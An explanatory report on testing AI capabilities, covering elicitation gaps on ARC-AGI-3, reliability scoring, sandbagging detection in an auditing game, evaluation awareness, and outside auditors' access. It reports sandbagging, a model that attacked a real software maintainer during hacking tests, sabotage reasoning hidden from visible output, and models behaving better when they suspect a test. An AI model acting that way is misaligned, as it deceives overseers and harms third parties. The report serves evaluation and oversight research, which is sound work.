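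Fine-tuning goes further by training the model on examples of the task. It can bring out skills that prompting has not, and it shows what people could do with the model if they had its weights. OpenAI's framework therefore mentions fine-tuning for models whose weights the company plans to release. Thousands of people may be free to train a model once its weights are published, whereas users may have no way to train one offered only through a website.

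In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of what the original training cost, or less than $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. Testers also need good examples and people who know the subject. They then have to judge whether the fine-tuning brought out an existing skill or taught a new one. If a few dozen examples bring out a broad ability, the model probably already had it, but this is much harder to judge after training on thousands of expert solutions.

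### What the gap used to be worth

Davidson and colleagues also tried to measure different improvements in a common unit. They divided the improvements into five kinds: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing the best of several solutions, and generating new training data. For each one they estimated a "compute-equivalent gain", meaning how many times more training compute it would have taken to improve the score by the same amount.

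Most of the improvements reviewed raised benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations is well under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for presuming systemic risk. With a fivefold gain, it would perform like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold, on the benchmark used to measure the gain. Yet the improvement might add almost nothing to the operations a regulator counts.

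These figures describe the models of 2023. Davidson and colleagues reviewed other people's results instead of running their own experiments. The gains varied by task, and two fivefold gains don't necessarily combine into a twenty-five-fold one. Developers have since built some of these techniques, such as reasoning before answering, into their models, so testers no longer have to add them.

### The gap on ARC-AGI-3

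The ARC-AGI-3 results give a more recent measure, because they include scores for several models in both a standard and an adapted setup. In the standard setup, every model gets the same simple interface and has to decide what to write in its notes. The adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning between moves and uses the memory features that the model's developer built.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. The table also has figures for three other models.

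| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

Each model had the same weights in both setups. The differences are minimum estimates of the elicitation gap. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, so the test can't measure how much harder a game it could have solved.

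Better elicitation also cost less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard run at maximum effort cost $26,098, while the adapted one cost $17,332. Even with no reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, well above its best standard result. In these games, retaining earlier conclusions evidently mattered more than reasoning longer about each move.

The setup can change which model scores higher. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's own results table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, without naming the setup. The same column lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, a score from the standard setup.

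Comparing scores obtained with different software makes progress look faster than it was. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised the 99.9% score in its *GPT-6 Astra*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. GPT-5.6's official score was 7.8%, so the like-for-like increase was 54.9 percentage points, which is still a huge improvement for less than two months.

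ARC Prize had a good reason for its standard setup. In its reply to OpenAI's July experiment, which The Decoder reported, it said that leaving out each company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. It now publishes both the standard and adapted scores, with labels, because they serve different purposes. A buyer comparing models might want the standard score, while the adapted score is more useful for judging whether a model can do a task at all.

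A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do a task. A long cyberattack makes demands similar to those of a puzzle game, since the attacker has to remember which passwords failed and which machines are already open. A harness that discarded reasoning after each command might hide the model's ability to finish an attack. Under OpenAI's three-test rule, that memory setting could then determine which safeguards the model gets.

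### Getting it right every time

An attacker can throw away 49 failures and use the fiftieth result. Someone who relies on a model for payroll or medical notes needs almost every result to be right, and a test that counts only the best of many tries is a poor measure of that reliability.

Kelly and colleagues built their exam to measure this kind of reliability. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and each model answered every question six times without tools. If a model gets c of its n answers right, the chances that at least one of k randomly chosen answers is right, and that all k are, are

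at least one right = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all right = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Kelly and colleagues used n = 6 and k = 4. They then multiplied the "all right" figures for the four questions in a group, so a full score requires 16 correct answers out of 16.

Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly all six times and gets the fourth right five times out of six. It has given 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth question leave out the mistake, so the model scores 33% for the group.

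The five best models got between 96% and 98% of answers right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences in accuracy also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every try had to be right.

GPT-6.2 Astra is more consistent than its accuracy alone would suggest. It is right 97.8% of the time, so if its errors were random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. Instead, its mistakes cluster on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Users can learn to avoid tasks like these, which they couldn't do if errors appeared unpredictably once in fifty tries.

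The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy work, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong. The questions weren't trivial for people either. Individual human answers to the original question in each group were right 90.8% of the time, and all four human testers agreed on the correct answer for 86 of the 136 original questions. Disagreements among four people aren't directly comparable to one model's inconsistency, but perfect consistency would be a demanding standard for a human office too.

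A model can therefore score high on capability tests and still be frustrating to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. At the hiring firm, a chatbot that scored 98% of CVs correctly would still mis-score eight of the 400 applicants. Ben's test proved that the chatbot can rank people, which helps answer whether someone could use it for hiring, but it didn't show whether the firm should.

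Reliability also matters to attackers whose plans have many steps, because every step has to work. A model that completes each of 20 steps with 98% probability finishes all of them only about two-thirds of the time. If a failed step sets off an alarm, the attacker may not get another try. This is why OpenAI counted consistency among the skills behind its High cybersecurity level. Occasional success is much more worrying when the danger needs only one correct answer, such as the design of a weapon.

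### What official guidance asks for

The EU's guidance on elicitation is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter came from working groups of experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Companies can use the voluntary Code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that they can also show compliance in other ways.

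Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2, which requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and to try to avoid both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Elicitation must match what potential misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. The methods listed include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools, rate limits and the amount of computation the model can use while answering.

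The requirement to match expected use is easier to check. A company that tested its model without the memory settings in its own product would clearly fall short. The "state of the art" requirement is harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to know what better testers could have achieved with the same model. Publishing the settings and letting others test the model would help, but companies differ in what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute found that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible limits on text length in its cybersecurity tests and the results of five tries in some tests related to weapons of mass destruction.

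METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomy, published an example protocol in March 2024. METR (2024) suggests that its elicitation guidelines could help with any test that depends on a model's capabilities. METR also tries not to make the protocol too conservative, because a tester who assumed that a model could have succeeded at every task it failed would have to treat every model as dangerous, which would make the test pointless.

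Testers can allow for the gap by examining each failure and setting aside those that seem spurious, meaning that the setup caused them and an attacker could easily fix it, as with a crashed tool. METR warns that this can overestimate a model's abilities if testers wrongly excuse some failures. Suppose a model solves 4 of 10 tasks and testers decide that 3 of the 6 failures were spurious. Leaving out those three raises the score from 40% to 57% (4 out of 7), while counting them as successes would raise it to 70%. Testers can avoid much of the guesswork by fixing the setup and running the tasks again.

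According to *Frontier Lag*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, treats any single benchmark result as a snapshot and tries to follow the trend across models and elicitation methods. Academic papers often don't give readers enough information to follow that trend. *Frontier Lag* calls the difference between what papers report and what models can do with better elicitation the "publication elicitation gap". A hospital that reads a paper about an old model, tested with one plain prompt, could badly underestimate what the current model can do with tools.

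### Whose work does the test measure?

Critics of heavy elicitation object that it can measure the software the tester built around the model. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the company's harness. The model's official score was 30.16%. If the harness added nearly 70 points, the higher score seems to reflect more than the model's own ability, though the two runs may not have used the same games.

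The objection to testing a model with tools is strongest when the tester has already solved the problem. If a programmer gives a model a program that solves mazes, a perfect score on mazes shows only that the model can run the program. But when ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it began with a maze solver, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols and wrote another program to check its predictions. ARC Prize had provided only an empty workspace, so it hadn't solved the game for the model. Even so, ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help.

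The best reply is that risk comes from the model and harness together. Someone attacking a hospital's network will use whatever is available. A test should therefore give the model the resources that a realistic user or attacker would have. This also limits how much elicitation is appropriate, because a result that needs $10 million and 50 specialists is little evidence of what a teenager could do.

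On that principle, the right test depends on the person the evaluator is worried about:

| Person | Realistic resources | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter using the ordinary product | Plain prompts, normal settings, one try per CV | Many different CVs, with a score for consistency |
| A criminal with a paid account | Free software, many tries, tricks for avoiding refusals | A version that doesn't refuse, with good tools and a large number of tries |
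| A skilled group with the model's weights | All of the above, plus fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on the dangerous task, with a budget the group could afford |

Evaluators still have to guess what each person could do, and their guesses can soon be out of date. Harnesses that take experts months to build may be free to download a year later. Davidson and colleagues expected control to be difficult because so many people could improve a finished model. OpenAI's framework accounts for such improvements by treating any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and by reassessing its tests as techniques improve.

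That reassessment may need to be frequent. ARC Prize dates GPT-5.6's official score to 9 July 2026, and OpenAI published its improved setup on 29 July. In under three weeks, the best estimate of what the model could do on the public games nearly tripled, although the model had not changed.

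## Can sandbagging be detected?

Better prompts, tools and memory settings raise a model's score when the testers' setup was lowering it. They may not help if the developer has arranged for the model to score badly, or if the model underperforms on its own.

Suppose a model could solve 65% of a set of hacking puzzles but solves only 30% in a test. The testers may have given it poor tools. Its developer may have trained it to fail on such puzzles to avoid paying for safeguards. Or the model may have inferred from the prompt that a high score would lead to restrictions, and given wrong answers on purpose. Only the second and third cases are sandbagging. Testers can fix poor tools themselves, but a regulator has to deal with a dishonest developer. If the model misled its developer, people have reason to doubt its other results too.

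A model can also end up hiding a capability without anyone planning it. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), training meant to remove dangerous knowledge may only suppress it, and training a model not to refuse openly may teach it to underperform quietly instead.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In the best-known case of a company rigging its own test results, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with engine software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It let the emission controls work fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

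Researchers at West Virginia University reported the discrepancy in 2014, after fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, when American regulators wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

The laboratory's instruments were accurate, but the car ran differently in the laboratory than on the road, so more tests of the same kind would have given the same result. An AI developer could try something similar, because well-known benchmarks have recognisable formats. Testers can make this harder by varying the format and by comparing test results with what the model does in ordinary use. But they can't look for the trick in the code, as they could with engine software, because a model's behaviour comes from its training.

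### A leaderboard score for a different model

Developers want low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities but high scores on public leaderboards, so they can also mislead people by making a model look more capable than it is. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had earned this rank with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena added it.

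Meta's announcement mentioned that the entry was an experimental chat version, but LMArena said the company should have made this clearer. Voters did prefer that version's answers, but Meta hadn't released it. A low score on a bioweapons test could mislead a regulator in the same way if the developer tested one version and sold another. Someone with access to both could compare digital fingerprints of the weights, though the instructions and tools around the model would also have to match.

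### Models with a password

To test whether a detection method works, researchers need models that they know are sandbagging. Much of the early work dates from 2024. As Taylor and colleagues recount, van der Weij and colleagues defined sandbagging for AI models and showed that a prompt could make a language model underperform specifically on tests of dangerous capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues studied "password-locked" models, which hide a capability unless the prompt contains a particular password. Researchers can use the password to measure what the model can really do, so they know how much it is hiding without it. Greenblatt and colleagues found that further training on a few examples could bring the hidden capability back.

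These experiments mostly measured whether testers could recover a capability they knew was there. A real evaluator also has to decide whether a model is hiding anything.

### The auditing game

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, published the results of a competition to detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks included reasoning problems, programming, hacking puzzles, expert-level science questions and tic-tac-toe.

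Two of the five models were sandbaggers. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task when the red team supplied its password. The other three were honest, meaning they weren't hiding any ability, and the red team's changes could not lower their scores by more than five points on the game's tasks. But the red team could give any model odd habits to confuse the investigators.

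To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for all three honest models. For each accusation, it also had to give a referee understandable evidence worth at least four points out of seven. It could compare each model with a small model that it knew to be honest, but not with the other four suspects.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The team got no feedback on its performance between the phases.

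| Model | What the red team had prepared | Blue team's probability, phase one | Blue team's probability, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only, with a habit of using double negatives | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest, with the same habit as Oak | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches languages while reasoning | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
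| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling every model honest. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because the rules rewarded extreme answers, so the table is a more reliable record of its verdicts than of its confidence.

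Five models are also too few to estimate an error rate. Someone guessing by coin toss would get one or none right about 19% of the time, and two or fewer half the time. The game is more useful for explaining why particular methods failed.

### Why the transcripts misled

The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers would have looked like ordinary mistakes to an investigator. In one question, the models had to count the musical instruments in a list that also included a couch and four chairs. With its password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11. Without it, Cedar counted the five trombones as one instrument and answered eight. The weaker model made the same mistake and some others, and answered six.

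The honest models often looked more suspicious. An AI agent that helped the blue team read the transcripts flagged Baobab as a sandbagger, partly because its score of 49.9% on the science questions was so close to half. The agent's explanation was that Baobab might have chosen that score to look neither weak nor strong.

The investigators also suspected Yew, which repeated commands that had already failed. Yew was a copy of the small honest model they were using for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. The extra layers made it look larger, so the investigators expected it to do better and mistook its ordinary weakness for sandbagging.

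Different prompts didn't help much either. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other instructions, including Bible verses, expecting the sandbaggers to improve more than the others. Oak improved by eight points on the hacking puzzles, which led to the team's only correct verdict in the first phase. But some honest models improved more than Cedar, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task.

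In an earlier practice game, the red team made only a token effort. One sandbagger sometimes made obviously intentional errors because the red team had trained it on examples from a model told to do badly. The blue team caught it by reading transcripts and accused no honest models, so reading transcripts may work against a crude sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training.

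### Probes inside the model

The blue team also used probes, which are small classifiers for detecting a pattern in a model's internal activity. The team trained them on each model's activity while it played an honest or a dishonest character, then checked whether the "dishonest" pattern appeared during the tests.

The probes gave clearly higher readings for Cedar on many tasks. This was the best evidence in the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust it enough to rely on it. After the game, the researchers found that the readings fell when they gave Cedar its password, which suggests the probes had picked up something connected with the sandbagging.

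The blue team had reasons to doubt the probes. They also reacted to double negatives and repeated multiple-choice options, habits the red team had given Baobab and Oak to try to cause false alarms. Maple's readings were too high because the investigators had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the problem disappeared with a larger set. The probes didn't work at all on Oak. The blue team told Oak to do badly and saw that the readings didn't rise, so it knew to ignore them.

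Later work hasn't removed these difficulties. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that probes vary in performance between models and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the blue team took a single correct solution from a stronger model, trained the suspect on it repeatedly and retested the suspect on the whole task. Cedar's scores rose sharply, above those it achieved with its password, and they rose most on the tasks where it had been underperforming most. The blue team correctly concluded that Cedar was a sandbagger.

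A big rise after so little training suggests that the ability was already there, but the honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the small comparison model gained 10 on some of the reasoning problems. Almost every model became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the computer opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win by copying the game in the example.

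The blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking puzzles, the only task on which Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers trained Oak on them after the game, its score rose by about 35 points. They think this would have exposed Oak, and that training Yew would have helped to clear Yew. Baobab would still have been difficult to judge. Even Oak's 35-point gain was a poor measure of how much it was hiding, since its password raised the score by only 13 points.

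Training on one task raised the score on another for Cedar, which was sandbagging broadly. Training on a science example, for instance, raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points. The same method had almost no effect on Oak. Training the models not to refuse requests didn't raise any model's score, although it had worked in some earlier studies.

### Removing sandbagging and detecting it

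Training on one correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Detecting sandbagging is harder than removing it because the tester also has to avoid accusing honest models. If the training raises a model's score from 30% to 65%, the tester knows that the model can solve about 65% of the puzzles, but not whether it was hiding that ability or only needed an example.

For a safety policy based on capability, the higher score may be enough. A laboratory deciding whether a model needs protection against hackers can use the 65% score, whatever the reason for the first result. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the test task before measuring dangerous capabilities, which corrects for weak testing as well as sandbagging. Outside testers can do this only if they have enough access to train the model.

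An investigator who wants to punish a developer for cheating, or to find out whether a model is misleading people, still needs to detect sandbagging. False alarms matter a lot if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and a check catches all 10 but also flags 10% of the other 990. It would flag 109 models, and 99 of them would not be sandbagging.

### Would this work on a real sandbagger?

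Training may have worked partly because of how the red team made its models. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that underperforms because of its own goals. A model with its own goals might perform well during training to avoid further changes and keep sandbagging elsewhere. If the training rewards good attempts instead of supplying a correct answer, a model could also fail so consistently that there is nothing to reward.

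The method also needs somebody to supply a correct answer, which is easy for a puzzle but may be impossible for an open-ended research project. All the tasks in the game had clear answers. Both sandbaggers were made from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, so other models might react differently.

The game may have been too hard for the investigators because the red team built the sandbagging directly into its models, so the models didn't have to work out when or how to sandbag. A real model might need to plan this in its written reasoning, where an investigator could read it. But the red team couldn't train its models specifically to defeat the probes, which a dishonest developer might do.

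### Simpler signs

Several researchers have looked in the answers themselves for evidence that is easier to gather. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrowed a method that psychologists use to catch people who fake memory problems. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing and guesses should get about 25% right. If the test has 100 questions, a guesser would get 15 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. A person who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

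When instructed to underperform, the small language models in the experiment tended to favour one position in the list rather than avoid the correct answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly across four positions, a model that always chooses B will score 25%, the same score expected from a model that doesn't know the answers.

A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), therefore shuffled the options and examined how often each position was chosen. A model that keeps choosing B wherever the correct answer moves is evidently not using the question's content. But an honest model that doesn't know the answers may also favour one letter, and the paper concedes that a sophisticated sandbagger could imitate a normal pattern. Neither method would have detected Cedar's sandbagging, because Cedar answered as a weaker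 model would.

Another approach is to ask the model the same questions with and without a reason to fail. *Propensities Please* (2026) compares a plain version of a test with one that warns the model that a high score will lead to the removal of some of its capabilities. If the score drops only after the warning, the model is probably holding back. This partly avoids the problem of not knowing the model's true ability, because the plain score serves as the comparison. The method would miss a model that underperformed in both versions. The researchers gave the model a goal and told it to underperform, so the experiment can't show how often models do this unprompted.

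A model's private reasoning can reveal more than its answers. In a separate study, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would continue sabotage that had begun earlier in a task. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning discussed sabotage while its visible output presented the work as harmless. The figure for two other Claude models was 5–8%. An investigator who read only the output would have missed these cases. However, Cedar shows that a model can underperform without any such reasoning to read.

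### Models that recognise a test

A model can sandbag selectively only if it has a cue for when to do so. For Cedar and Oak, the cue was the absence of a password. A model without such a cue would have to recognise the test from its contents, an ability called evaluation awareness. This ability affects tests of behaviour as well as capability, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual.

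The institute faced this problem when it investigated an incident in its own tests. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 hacking exercises with internet access and without Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

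Mythos 5 had described its targets as fictional "personas". To test whether this mistake explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They restarted the task just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

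When asked separately, Mythos 5 often answered that continuing would harm a real person. This was correct but predicted its behaviour poorly, so an evaluator can't ask about behaviour instead of testing it. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never continued the attack. The researchers read its reasoning and thought this might be partly because it was more aware that it could be under test.

### Why did the newer Claude models attack less?

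Järviniemi and colleagues then ran a larger test with 100 invented hacking exercises to see how often models would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
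| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The fall after Mythos 5 may be a great improvement, but the newer Claude models also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, Mythos 5 identified it in 45% of its answers, less often than the newer models did.

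Two explanations therefore remain open. Anthropic may have trained the newer models to respect the limits of a task, or they may have become better at recognising a test and behave well only when they do. The overall attack rate can't separate these, because it is an average:

attack rate = s × a₁ + (1 − s) × a₂,

where s is the share of runs in which the model recognises a test, a₁ is its attack rate in those runs and a₂ is its attack rate in the others.

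Suppose one model recognises the test in 98% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 60% of the rest. Its overall attack rate is 0.02 × 60%, or 1.2%. Another model attacks in 1.2% of runs whether it recognises the test or not. Both models have the same overall attack rate, but the first would be about 50 times as likely to attack in a real task that it didn't mistake for a test.

Researchers could look only at the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test, but the first model would provide about six of these in 300 runs. Even those six could be misleading, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

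The models' reasons for stopping are some evidence of better alignment. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 also mentioned obstacles, so its score of 0% may reflect a lack of skill or opportunity more than restraint. But a model that knew it was in an alignment test might also say that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The institute's report says only that it can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

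The opposite error is also possible, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack in the belief that nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such attacks seriously, because Mythos 5 wrongly called its real target a simulation. They also cite an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card, where OpenAI reported that GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use.

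More realistic tests would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the models tested couldn't reliably tell the institute's simulated transcripts from real ones. That may change as models improve, so tests would need to be checked again for each new model. Developers can also monitor what models do in ordinary use, much as the researchers in West Virginia tested Volkswagen's cars outside the laboratory. A model may still mistake real work for a test, but it has less reason to when the work is ordinary.

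## What access do outside checkers need?

Outside checkers, meaning researchers, auditors and regulators who don't work for the developer, can test only the claims their access allows. Checking a claim may require anything from a web browser to the developer's private records. Investigators could show that the model Cedar was sandbagging only after they were able to train it, which a commercial chatbot's customers often can't do.

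### Matching claims to access

| A developer's claim | Access that could test it | What a checker could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| "This product isn't meant for recruitment" | Public documents, including old versions of the website | Private contracts and sales pitches |
| "It identifies AI-written text with 98% accuracy" | Queries to the released system | Later updates to the product |
| "The model can't carry out a cyberattack" | Queries to a version without refusals or filters | A skill that the model is hiding or that better tools would bring out |
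| "The low score isn't sandbagging" | Fine-tuning | Whether the training revealed a skill or taught it |
| "The model behaves well even when it doesn't suspect a test" | Model internals and unedited private reasoning | Suspicions that the model doesn't write down and probes don't detect |
| "Training took less than 10²⁶ operations" | Training records and computing bills | Runs that the developer left out of the records |
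| "We follow our own safety framework" | Staff interviews, checked against internal documents | Whatever staff don't know or are afraid to mention |
| "Hardly anyone uses it to choose job applicants" | Usage logs | What a recruiter does with the answer afterwards |

Checking a claim that a model can't do something takes much more access than checking a claim that it can, because the checker has to rule out refusals, poor tools and hidden skills. Even full access to the writing assistant wouldn't show how many recruiters use it to rank applicants, because that evidence is in the logs and in the recruiters' offices.

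### Are queries enough?

Until 2024, as far as the public knew, companies that invited outside auditors mostly let them enter prompts and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors needed more. They call this kind of access black-box and compare it with three others:

- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its next word.
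- White-box access covers the weights and internal activity, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model.
- Outside-the-box access covers the development process, including source code, training data, internal test results and details of how customers use the system.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so black-box auditors must guess which ones matter and may miss a rare failure, such as one that only a secret phrase triggers. They also can't test a system's parts separately. If Claude Fable 5 declines a question about a virus, the refusal may come from the model or from a classifier in front of it. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues therefore want every audit to state what access the auditors had.

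Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and would benefit from deeper access. Developers have an interest too, and Casper and colleagues note that when Google lobbied on the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access. Queries show how the actual system behaves, whatever its design, and are less risky than handing over the weights. The two papers hardly conflict, because black-box access can be enough to check some claims but not others.

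Later evidence fits that reading. Independent testers found that Workado's detector was right about half the time, and they didn't need its code to do so. In one small game on sandbagging, training the model worked better than querying or probing it. Judging by that result, permission to fine-tune a model is currently more useful to outside checkers than permission to look inside it.

Auditors also need early access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also can't reveal whether the company monitors all internal use or how its staff respond to a warning. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions before release since GPT-4, but a company's own staff may use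 a model long before customers do.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

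OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations, each with its own subject. OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask the organisations to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo, Goodfire and METR at length, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce.

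| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including what existing tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
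| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect things like deception | Six weeks from early December, with no publication of results about internal-only models |

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

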